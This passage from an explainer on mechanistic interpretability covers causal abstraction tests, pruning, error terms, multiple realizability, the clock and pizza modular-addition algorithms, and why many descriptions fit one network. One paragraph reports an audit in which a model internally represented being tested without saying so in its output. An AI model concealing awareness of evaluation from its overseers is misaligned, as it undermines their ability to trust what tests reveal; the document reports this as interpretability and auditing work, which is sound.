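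Up to layer 4, DAS could find each number separately. By layer 11, it could find only the complete sum. In the layers between, the descriptions with single numbers or partial sums fitted only some of the swaps. X + Y did better than the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can't use Z when it processes Y. The complete sum, which Pîslar and colleagues call the trivial model, fitted perfectly at every layer, but this shows only that something in the layer determines the answer.

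The combined model assigns each input to one description and leaves the variables of the others empty. To find the assignment, the method builds a graph of all the inputs for each description and weights each connection by the share of the two swaps between its inputs that succeed. For each description, a greedy search then collects the largest group of inputs it can find with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above a chosen minimum. The description with the largest group keeps those inputs, and the search continues with the rest. Any inputs left over go to the trivial model.

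The user can now trade coverage against faithfulness. Coverage, which Pîslar and colleagues call strength, is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. On the addition task at layer 7, combinations covered more inputs than single descriptions when the required IIA was 90% or higher, but not when it was 80%.

The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. When the required IIA was 100%, no single description covered more than half of the inputs. A combination of X and X′, the value of X after any negation directly in front of it, covered 75%, and another combination covered 88%.

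These figures need a baseline. X′ is true for 32 of the 64 inputs, and swapping it among those inputs should change nothing, so even a site with no influence could cover half the inputs perfectly. A second such site, for X, could cover half of the remainder, which brings the total to 75%. The first combination therefore does no better than two idle sites could. The second does, because idle sites could also cover at most 75% with its two descriptions. (In the addition task this loophole is much smaller, since an idle site could cover only a tenth of the inputs for each description.)

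The required IIA also applies only to swaps within a group. In the equality network, assigning B1 to H1 gives perfect IIA within each of the two cliques, which together cover all sixteen inputs, but 80 of the 96 swaps between the cliques fail. Anyone who reports a combined description should therefore also report its accuracy on swaps between groups.

### Deriving the description by pruning

Another approach starts with the network and removes parts of it. *Efficient Discovery of Approximate Causal Abstractions via Neural Mechanism Sparsification* (Asiaee, 2026) uses pruning, normally a way to make networks smaller, to search for approximate abstractions. The method replaces a neuron with a constant or a weighted sum of neurons that it keeps, then folds the replacement into the next layer's weights.

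In the equality network, K1 − K2 always equals K3 − K4, because both are the difference between the sizes of the two input differences. We can therefore replace K2 with K1 − K3 + K4, and the output becomes

```
Y = ReLU(2·K1 − 1.99·K3 + 0.01·K4)
```

This twelve-neuron network gives the same output as the original on every input, and also after any swap in the first hidden layer. But if both pairs differ and we swap in K3 = 0 from an input whose first pair matches, the original gives C = 1, while the pruned network has Y = 0.01 and gives C = 0. The replacement for K2 depends on K3, unlike the original K2. A pruned network therefore has to pass its own interchange tests, even if its output is correct on every ordinary input.

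To choose which neurons to replace, Asiaee estimates the damage from each replacement with a second-order approximation. The estimate is simple when we replace a neuron with its mean and the next layer produces the output scores. Each score then changes by the neuron's distance from its mean, multiplied by a weight. Squaring these changes, adding them up and averaging over inputs gives

```
damage = (variance of the neuron) × (sum of its squared outgoing weights)
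```

An older method scores neurons only by their variance, which can be misleading. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but the neuron's variance is 100 times larger. Asiaee rescaled neurons by random factors between 0.01 and 100 and kept half of them each time. The new score always selected the same neurons. With the variance score, the overlap between the selections before and after rescaling fell to 0.35, about the same as with random choice.

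The table shows the IIA of pruned image classifiers without further training. Pruning affected only the last hidden layer. In each swap, each kept neuron had a one-half chance of being replaced.

| Neurons kept | CIFAR-10, new score | CIFAR-10, variance | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-100, new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85.8% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 62.8% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 66.6% | 53.8% | 36.9% |
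| 25% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 37.8% | 15.9% |

Both scores clearly beat random choice, but their gain over variance is small, and at 75% and 50% it is not statistically significant. The descriptions are also still large. The CIFAR-10 layer has 256 neurons, and a version with 192 of them gives a different answer in one of every seven swaps. Pruning does not explain what the remaining neurons represent, either.

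Further training can hide such errors. Asiaee pruned one layer of a small image transformer and then trained it for ten more epochs. Accuracy returned to within 0.7 points of the original 84.62% with every pruning method, including random pruning. This recovery is useful for compression, but it is weak evidence about the original network, because the extra training may have changed how the network computes its answers.

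*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) derives the high-level variables themselves from the network. It proves that an existing causal discovery algorithm finds a valid abstraction when many low-level variables do similar jobs and a few underlying factors can summarise them. The evidence so far comes from simulations and a qualitative look at a network that does arithmetic.

### Keeping the remainder in view

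We can also keep the error in the description as a separate term. Anthropic's circuit tracing (Ameisen et al., 2025) does this with a replacement model, in which a trained substitute with more readable units performs part of the network's computation. For a given prompt, an error node stores the difference between the original activation and the substitute's version. Adding this difference back restores the original output on that prompt.

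This exactness can fail if the input changes while the error node stays fixed. Suppose our description of the equality network represents the size of the first difference, H1 + H2, by H1 alone. On the input (0, 1, 0, 0), H1 is 0 and the true sum is 1, so the error node holds 1 and the description gives the right answer, C = 0. If we change X2 to 0 but leave the error node at 1, the description still gives C = 0, while the network gives C = 1. The error node preserved the answer on the original input without explaining how the network computed it. In half of the cases where the first pair differs, the error node holds the entire difference, so a reader needs to know the size of the error as well as the readable part of the description.

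For large models, one can measure the remainder by leaving it out and checking how much worse the model performs. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated this loss for the best sparse autoencoders of the time. Inserting one at a single layer typically reduced a language model's text prediction to about the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several autoencoders, which can increase the loss further.

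Bushnaq argues that the usual figures conceal this because they treat all increases in loss alike. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, since low losses are much harder to reach. Another common figure compares the damage with that from setting the whole layer to zero. Suppose the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the autoencoder and 10 with the layer at zero. The autoencoder then "recovers" 97% of the loss, although 0.2 may represent a large share of the training. (Neel Nanda replied that converting losses into computing power is hard to do accurately, so Bushnaq's figures are rough.)

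### When the repair is too large

Each of these repairs adds a condition, a variable, another algorithm or an error term to the description. Enough additions can make any description exact. For instance, we could give each of the sixteen inputs its own group in the equality network, but that would only reproduce the lookup table.

An exact description can also be short and still lose what made the original useful. With arbitrary numbers as inputs, the equality circuit leaks. If p and q are the sizes of the two differences, the following rule is always right:

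```
C = 0 if |p − q| > 0.99·(p + q), otherwise C = 1
```

But the exact rule no longer refers to whether either pair matches. The circuit is more useful for learning what the network is for, despite its 0.67% error on random inputs, but someone who has to rule out every failure needs the exact rule. A repair is worthwhile if it lets its user answer a question about new inputs or edits with less work than running the network.

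For large models, some of the researchers who worked longest on complete descriptions have turned to other goals. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim to fully understand a network's mechanisms by breaking it into interpretable components, but now concentrates on work that could help AI safety within about 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

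Lindsey says that a complete account has proven difficult, but much of the case for the change is based on urgency. Developers need to investigate misbehaviour now, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The change is therefore good evidence that complete descriptions are not yet practical, but weaker evidence that they are impossible.

One of the alternatives doesn't aim for a complete description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped auditors find cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. However, a description of one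 activation is not an algorithm, and the training doesn't directly reward faithfulness.

Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, is more optimistic about understanding mechanisms. The informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that most neurons are understandable as they are, even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, researchers could study the network directly, without a substitute that leaves some of the computation unexplained.

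This would remove one source of error, but it wouldn't make the description small. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports Goodfire's finding that dropping the weakest 92% of neuron activations in certain layers raised the loss by 2.9%. By Bushnaq's argument, we would need to convert that increase into computing power before calling it small. If a model had a million neurons in those layers, the remaining 8% would still be 80,000 activations, far more than anyone could follow as the steps of an algorithm.

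## When several descriptions pass the same test

Even when a description needs no repair, other algorithms incompatible with it can pass the same test on the same network. The description is then non-identifiable by that test, and we may not know which algorithm to believe. People often confuse this with multiple realizability, the philosophical term for the fact that one algorithm can run in many different networks. When many networks do run the same algorithm, what we learn about one of them may apply to the rest.

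### One algorithm in different machines

Putnam (1967) used multiple realizability in *Psychological Predicates* to argue that mental states are not brain states. An octopus can presumably be hungry, although its nervous system is very unlike ours. If hunger were a physical-chemical state, that same state would have to occur in octopuses, mammals and every other creature that gets hungry. Putnam thought this unlikely. He proposed that a mental state is a functional state, defined by how it connects inputs, outputs and other states.

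Fodor (1974) extended the argument to whole sciences in *Special Sciences*. His example was Gresham's law in economics, which holds that bad money drives out good. Money can be coins, banknotes or strings of shells, which have no interesting physical property in common. So although every payment is a physical event, no law of physics corresponds to Gresham's law.

Kim (1992) replied in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* with the example of jade, which is the name of two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every sample we have tested was jadeite, the results don't support a generalization about nephrite. Kim argued that a mental state with very different physical realizations has the same problem. Either the realizations are similar enough to share laws, and so aren't very different, or we can't assume that what we learn about one holds for another.

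We can test this on the equality network by replacing its first hidden layer and leaving the rest unchanged:

```
H1 = ReLU(X1 + X2 − 1)        H2 = ReLU(1 − X1 − X2)
H3 = ReLU(X3 + X4 − 1)        H4 = ReLU(1 − X3 − X4)
```

The new neurons detect matches instead of differences. On binary inputs, H1 + H2 is now 1 when the first pair matches and 0 when it doesn't. The later layers still work because the answer depends only on whether the two sums are equal. The new network therefore runs the same circuit on binary inputs, with a different rule for reading B1 and B2.

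On the input (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), both pairs match. The original network outputs C = 1. In the new one, H1 + H2 is 0 and H3 + H4 is 1, so Y = 0.01 and C = 0. Someone who had tested only the original on fractions and expected the same result from the new network would have been wrong, as Kim's argument suggests. But the circuit described both networks only for binary inputs, and its predictions hold for both on those inputs. We can transfer conclusions from one network to the other only if they follow from the shared algorithm.

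Polger and Shapiro (2016), in *The Multiple Realization Book*, doubt that multiple realization is as common as Putnam and Fodor assumed. They count two things as different realizations only if the things do the same job in different ways, so a red corkscrew and a blue one don't qualify. By this standard, renumbering a network's neurons doesn't produce a second realization, but detecting matches instead of differences arguably does.

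### The clock and the pizza

Trained networks offer a fairer test than networks built to make a point. A popular task is modular addition, in which a sum starts again at 0 when it reaches a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and found two different algorithms.

Both algorithms begin by placing each number on a circle. The number a gets the angle w·a, where w is 2πk/59 for some whole number k, and the network stores the point (cos(w·a), sin(w·a)). The clock algorithm adds the two angles. On a clock face, with 30° per hour, 10 + 3 becomes 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same as 30°, or one o'clock. Adding angles in this form requires multiplication, since cos(u + v) = cos u·cos v − sin u·sin v.

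The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this point is at an angle of 15°, 0.26 of the way from the centre to the edge of the circle. Doubling the angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. For other pairs, the midpoint may lie on the opposite side of the centre, but doubling the angle removes this 180° difference. This method needs only absolute values, each of which a network can build from two ReLUs.

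The weakness of the pizza is pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. Each algorithm gives every candidate answer c a score, and the scores show the weakness:

```
clock:   cos(w·(a + b − c))
pizza:   |cos(w·(a − b)/2)| · cos(w·(a + b − c))
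```

The extra factor is close to 0 when a and b are nearly opposite on a circle. Trained networks use several circles with different values of k, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another.

The transformer with ordinary attention learned the clock, and one with constant attention, which can't multiply its inputs as the clock does, learned the pizza. Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles. With one circle, the pizza network got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. The clock network got every sum right with three circles, and its accuracy didn't depend on a − b. With one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

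The researchers also measured how a small change in each input's stored point affects the scores. The pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two points, so changing either one has the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one point depends on the other. The average similarity between the two effects was 99% for the pizza network and 33% for the clock network.

These results show that two networks can compute the same function using different algorithms. In Marr's terms, the networks match at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. The results don't show that different networks can implement the same algorithm.

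### A more abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They base their account of it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists.

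A neuron can group numbers by remainder. If the modulus is 66, a neuron with frequency 11 computes cos(2π·11a/66), which has the same value for all numbers a with the same remainder after division by 6. If the modulus is 67, which is prime, no exact groups exist, but adding 6 to a moves the neuron's angle by 66/67 of a full turn, so its value hardly changes. McCracken and colleagues call the resulting groups approximate cosets. In their algorithm, the network uses a few randomly chosen frequencies. Each frequency gives high scores to an approximate group of candidate answers, and only the right answer scores highly at every frequency.

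They prove how few frequencies this takes. If n is the modulus and m the number of frequencies, the right answer beats every other by more than δ·m, with probability at least ρ, whenever

```
m  >  (2·ln n − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)
```

For a modulus of n = 59, with ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough. Multiplying the modulus by 100 only raises the number to eight.

In trained clocks, pizzas and multi-layer perceptrons, the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus n. In most settings, McCracken and colleagues could also replace the neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy, although the later layers of transformers needed waves in a + b as well as in a and b separately. When the modulus was 66, networks tended to learn frequencies that produce exact groups. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trained embedding don't fit the template. They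 learn about n/2 frequencies, and the researchers don't know why adding a layer or an embedding reduces that number.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) presents the related hypothesis that all these architectures compute the same map from a torus (the surface of a ring) to a circle, through different intermediate stages. Each point on the torus represents a pair of points on circles.

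In both algorithms, each frequency contributes cos(w·(a + b − c)) multiplied by some strength, which is always 1 in the clock and depends on a − b in the pizza. The unifying description "each frequency favours answers near a + b" is therefore true of both networks, but it doesn't predict that the pizza fails on nearly opposite pairs. As an account of the pizza network, it is compatible with the pizza description but less detailed, while the clock description conflicts with the pizza description because the two predict different scores. Whether the networks run "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail we include in the algorithm.

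### Comparing networks without describing them

For most tasks, nobody has the formulas. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require them. It treats two descriptions as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

One method for comparing two networks starts by making variants of each, changing parts that don't contribute to the behaviour. It then tests whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Similarity here means how well a linear map converts one set of activations into the other. If the two networks share an algorithm, the variant should be the closer match only about half the time, and the score is near 1. If the variant is always the closer match, the score is 0.

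Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. The researchers built 100 transformers for each algorithm, with various architectures and weights. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 for pairs with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 for pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm, so the score also reflects how closely related two algorithms are.

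They then applied the test to language models of 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on the task with two names. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one subnetwork for this task and Pythia models use another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the result is right, researchers could study the smallest Pythia model and apply the findings to the largest.

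This second experiment is weaker evidence than the first. Models in one family share training data and an architecture, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. The test also requires someone to know which parts of a model don't matter. It is still useful, because researchers who compare two descriptions directly may be comparing two arbitrary choices.

### When networks have to agree

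In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) start from the idea that a harder task has fewer solutions, so networks that solve it should be more alike. They distinguish two kinds of likeness. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one layer's activations into the other's, and strongly aligned if their individual neurons match, apart from order and scale.

Their first theorem gives conditions under which weak alignment implies strong alignment. If the next layer uses a ReLU neuron, that layer's activations bend where the neuron's input crosses 0. A linear map can't create or remove a bend. So if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after the ReLU, their bends must occur for the same inputs, and each used neuron must have a partner in the other network. The guaranteed share of matching neurons depends on the task. For example, if the task requires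 at least 60 used neurons in a layer of 100, at least 60% of the neurons match.

The second theorem shows that if two networks are weakly aligned in their last layer and have no redundant neurons, their earlier layers must be strongly aligned. The only exceptions are weight settings that have probability zero when weights are random.

Our two equality networks show what can happen when these conditions fail. They produce the same Y on all sixteen inputs, but no linear map turns the original network's first hidden layer into the new one's, because the original layer is identical for (0, 0) and (1, 1) while the new layer differs. The theorem doesn't cover this pair because both networks have redundant neurons. For example, K2 can be computed from the other K neurons, as we saw when pruning. The theorem doesn't cover clocks and pizzas either, because their last layers aren't weakly aligned.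 They give the same answers, but the pizza's scores contain a factor that depends on a − b.

Yamins and Nayebi think agreement between networks, and even between networks and brains, is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks. They name two assumptions that nobody has checked yet: that real systems are close to minimal, and that training avoids the exceptional weight settings even though it doesn't pick weights at random. The evidence so far is encouraging for image networks, where copies of one architecture trained from different starting weights are close to weakly aligned before each nonlinearity. In transformers, the neuron-by-neuron result applies to the MLP layers and has a counterpart for attention heads, but it doesn't apply to single coordinates of the residual stream.

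Even perfect agreement between two networks would leave half of the problem unsolved. If every neuron in one network has a matching neuron in the other, any description that fits one network also fits the other, even if it fits for the wrong reasons.

### Does a rock run every program?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had argued in 1967 that mental states are functional states, raised an extreme form of this problem in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that an ordinary rock implements every finite automaton, meaning every machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them.

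Suppose the automaton alternates between states A and B. Over five seconds, the rock passes through five physical states, s1 to s5, which all differ slightly because its surroundings keep changing. We define A as "s1, s3 or s5" and B as "s2 or s4". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton does, and each of its states causes the next. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs, so if running the right program were enough to have a mind, rocks would have minds.

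Chalmers (1996) replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that Putnam's translation covers only the states the rock entered, while an automaton's rule also determines what would have happened from any other state. He showed that requiring the translation to cover those other cases is still too weak, because a system with just a clock and a dial can meet that requirement for any automaton without inputs. He therefore also required the automaton's state to have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system, and those parts to affect one another as the rule specifies.

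Both requirements have counterparts in causal abstraction. Interventions test what would have happened, and a constructive abstraction gives each variable its own group of neurons. The lookup network for the equality task fails the second requirement because no separate groups of its detectors can stand for B1 and B2. Sutter and colleagues proved that the problem returns if we may relabel the activations however we like before grouping them. Geiger and colleagues regard that theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than the original ones.

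Chalmers's requirements rule out the rock. They were never meant to leave exactly one description of each system, and in practice they don't.

### Counting the descriptions of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many descriptions fit a small network in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, which predates the comparison of error measures by Méloux and others. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The network is small enough to test almost every possible description.

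They ran every subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read every neuron in each of these as a logic gate by drawing a boundary between activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1. On average, 535.8 combinations of gates fitted each subnetwork, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could represent their variables. Both algorithms could be mapped onto the network, in 159 different ways altogether, each with an IIA of 100%.

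When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted subnetwork, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect assignment. These figures exclude networks where the search found nothing, and the subnetwork counts are lower bounds because the researchers skipped the denser subnetworks.

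Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of descriptions that passed the test, up to about four gates. This fits the idea behind contravariance, although that theory is about different networks rather than different descriptions of one network. Training to a lower error made little difference.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers contained 3,209 subnetworks that reproduced the output. If the earlier layers contain any valid subnetwork, the whole network has at least 3,209.

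### How many of these are real rivals?

The totals overstate the disagreement. We can see one reason in a network for XOR that we build by hand:

```
S = ReLU(A + B)        T = ReLU(A + B − 1)        output = S − 2·T
```

A positive output counts as 1, and anything else as 0. S is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many inputs are 1, and T is 1 only if both are. If values above 0.5 count as true, S means "at least one" and T means "both". The output could then be described as "S but not T" or as "exactly one of S and T". These gates differ only when S is false and T is true, which no input produces.

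With (1, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, swapping S gives S = 0 and T = 1. The output is then −2, which counts as 0. "S but not T" predicts 0, and "exactly one" predicts 1. This one swap therefore rules out "exactly one", although that description agreed with every ordinary run.

Méloux and colleagues tested their gate readings only on ordinary runs, so many of the readings, which average 535.8 per subnetwork, may be of this kind. They list all 24 readings for one subnetwork of a second XOR network. These use only six sets of boundaries, and each set appears with four combinations of gates that differ only on values that never occur together.

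The six sets that remain needn't contradict one another either. In half of them, one neuron distinguishes "both inputs are 1" from everything else, and in the other half it distinguishes "both are 0". The neuron's activation must therefore differ between zero, one and two active inputs, as S does in our network. "S is above 0.5" and "S is above 1.5" are both true and useful statements about S, and both follow from "S counts the active inputs".

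The assignments with perfect IIA passed a harder test, but they also include near-duplicates. In the second network, the formulas "at least one, and not both" and "neither both nor neither" both fit. They put the same two gates in the same neurons and differ only in swapping the meanings of 0 and 1.

Méloux and colleagues also count two descriptions as incompatible if they locate the same algorithm in different places. This can be too strict. In the equality network, swapping the inputs X1 and X2 together works as well as swapping H1 and H2, because the information passes through both pairs, so either intervention can change the verdict. The two descriptions conflict only if we also claim that the comparison has already taken place at the chosen location, which is false of the inputs.

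There is a general reason why exact descriptions conflict less often than their number suggests. Suppose two algorithms, G and H, are both exact abstractions of a network L and read its output in the same way. For any intervention i that both of them cover,

```
output of G under ω_G(i)  =  translated output of L under i  =  output of H under ω_H(i)
```

Both algorithms therefore predict the same correct output, but they can use different variables. For example, we can describe the second hidden layer of the equality network by the two verdicts or by the number of pairs that differ, with C = 1 if that number is 0 or 2. The verdicts determine the number, so the second description is a coarser account of the same process.

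Two exact descriptions can predict different outputs only in cases that at least one of them doesn't cover, as the two earlier rules for reading B1 do for the state (1, 1). If two descriptions predict different outputs for a case that both are meant to cover, at least one of them isn't exact, and running the network on that case will show which.

### Is one good description enough?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that a description doesn't need to be unique as long as it lets its users predict and control the network. For many purposes this is right. If two descriptions make the same correct predictions about every case we care about, we can use whichever is easier.

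Controlling the network's behaviour can require knowing more than one of these subnetworks, though. Each of the 85 computes XOR by itself, so someone who has found one may not know what to remove to stop the behaviour, because one of the other 84 may still compute it. An auditor who must establish that a network never uses some piece of information has the same difficulty, because finding one route that doesn't use it doesn't rule out others that do.

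A second answer is to make the causal test stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a description should account for all the states of the network, and that anyone who leaves a part out should justify this causally. Such a test would rule out the "exactly one" gate and any subnetwork that omits parts that affect the behaviour. But we shouldn't expect it to leave only one description. Closure allows at most one high-level rule for each state map, but a network can have many state maps that satisfy closure.

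In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that there is one correct explanation to aim for, an idealised one contained in the network's own computations. They count a description as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer. This rightly excludes descriptions that match only the outputs. But comparing a step such as "the first pair matches" with the activations H1 = 0 and H2 = 0 requires a translation, and different translations can be equally exact, so even a unique computation may not have a unique summary.

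### Simplicity and other virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a companion paper by the same researchers, proposes criteria for choosing between explanations. It begins with a real dispute in which two research teams studied the same model of group multiplication, a generalisation of modular addition, and proposed incompatible mechanisms. Both explanations had appeared valid. The paper borrows from the philosophy of science a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

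Simplicity is the most familiar criterion for choosing among descriptions, but it has at least three measures. We can count the things an explanation mentions, measure the length of its description, or measure the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently. For the equality task, a lookup table can have a single intermediate variable, the number of the input, while the circuit has two. The table is simpler by the first measure, but it needs sixteen entries, while the circuit repeats one short rule three times. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one description in their experiments, and they ask whether we should reject an explanation because it has one more node.

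Another virtue is being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it with the quantity

```
log(probability of the data under the explanation) − complexity of the explanation
```

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit increases this quantity. In our XOR network, replacing "S but not T" with "exactly one of S and T" does not lower the score when the data come only from ordinary runs. If we include swaps, the edited version assigns probability 0 to an observed result, and its score drops without limit. The criterion's usefulness therefore depends on which experiments we run.

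Another virtue of an explanation is fruitfulness, which is success on data that nobody had when the explanation was proposed. It seems the hardest of the listed virtues to satisfy by accident. Simplicity can break ties, but a simple explanation is more likely to be true only if the network itself is simple in the relevant way, and training doesn't guarantee that.

### What happens on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues put most weight on generalisation. For a single network and a completely specified task, they find it hard to see what we could demand beyond an exact match under some translation. But we are rarely in that situation. The task is usually open-ended, and we may want to predict how the network will behave after further training as well as on new inputs.

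They illustrate this with a child who can judge whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, the ability should carry over to a pair of arrows that point up or down. If the child fails with arrows, whatever we took to represent "same" did so only for a limited range of pictures. They doubted the relabelling of the answer-first circuit for the same reason.

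When two descriptions are both exact on the original cases, generalisation is a reason to prefer one over the other. Researchers favour linear maps for the same reason, though they have no proof that linear maps are correct. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction on maps to differ between kinds of systems and tasks.

New inputs don't always distinguish between rival descriptions. If the network keeps giving correct answers, every algorithm that solves the task predicts them, even one that badly misdescribes the network's internals. The clock and pizza algorithms both predict that 10 + 3 is 1 on a clock face. The informative cases are those where the network fails or has been damaged. After removing all but one circle, Zhong and colleagues could use the pizza algorithm to predict which sums the network would get wrong, errors that the clock algorithm gave no reason to expect.

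We must also choose how to describe errors. Suppose a network matches the equality circuit except that it treats one unequal pair as equal. We can describe it exactly by writing the exception into the rule for B1, or we can keep the original circuit and say that the network misrepresents that pair. Geiger and colleagues point out that only the second description lets us call the result a mistake. They suggest it may explain more if, for example, the larger system tends to correct such errors. The first description is better for predicting what the network does now, but the second may be better for predicting what further training will change.

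Some rival descriptions might pass every test. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever makes a given problem easier.
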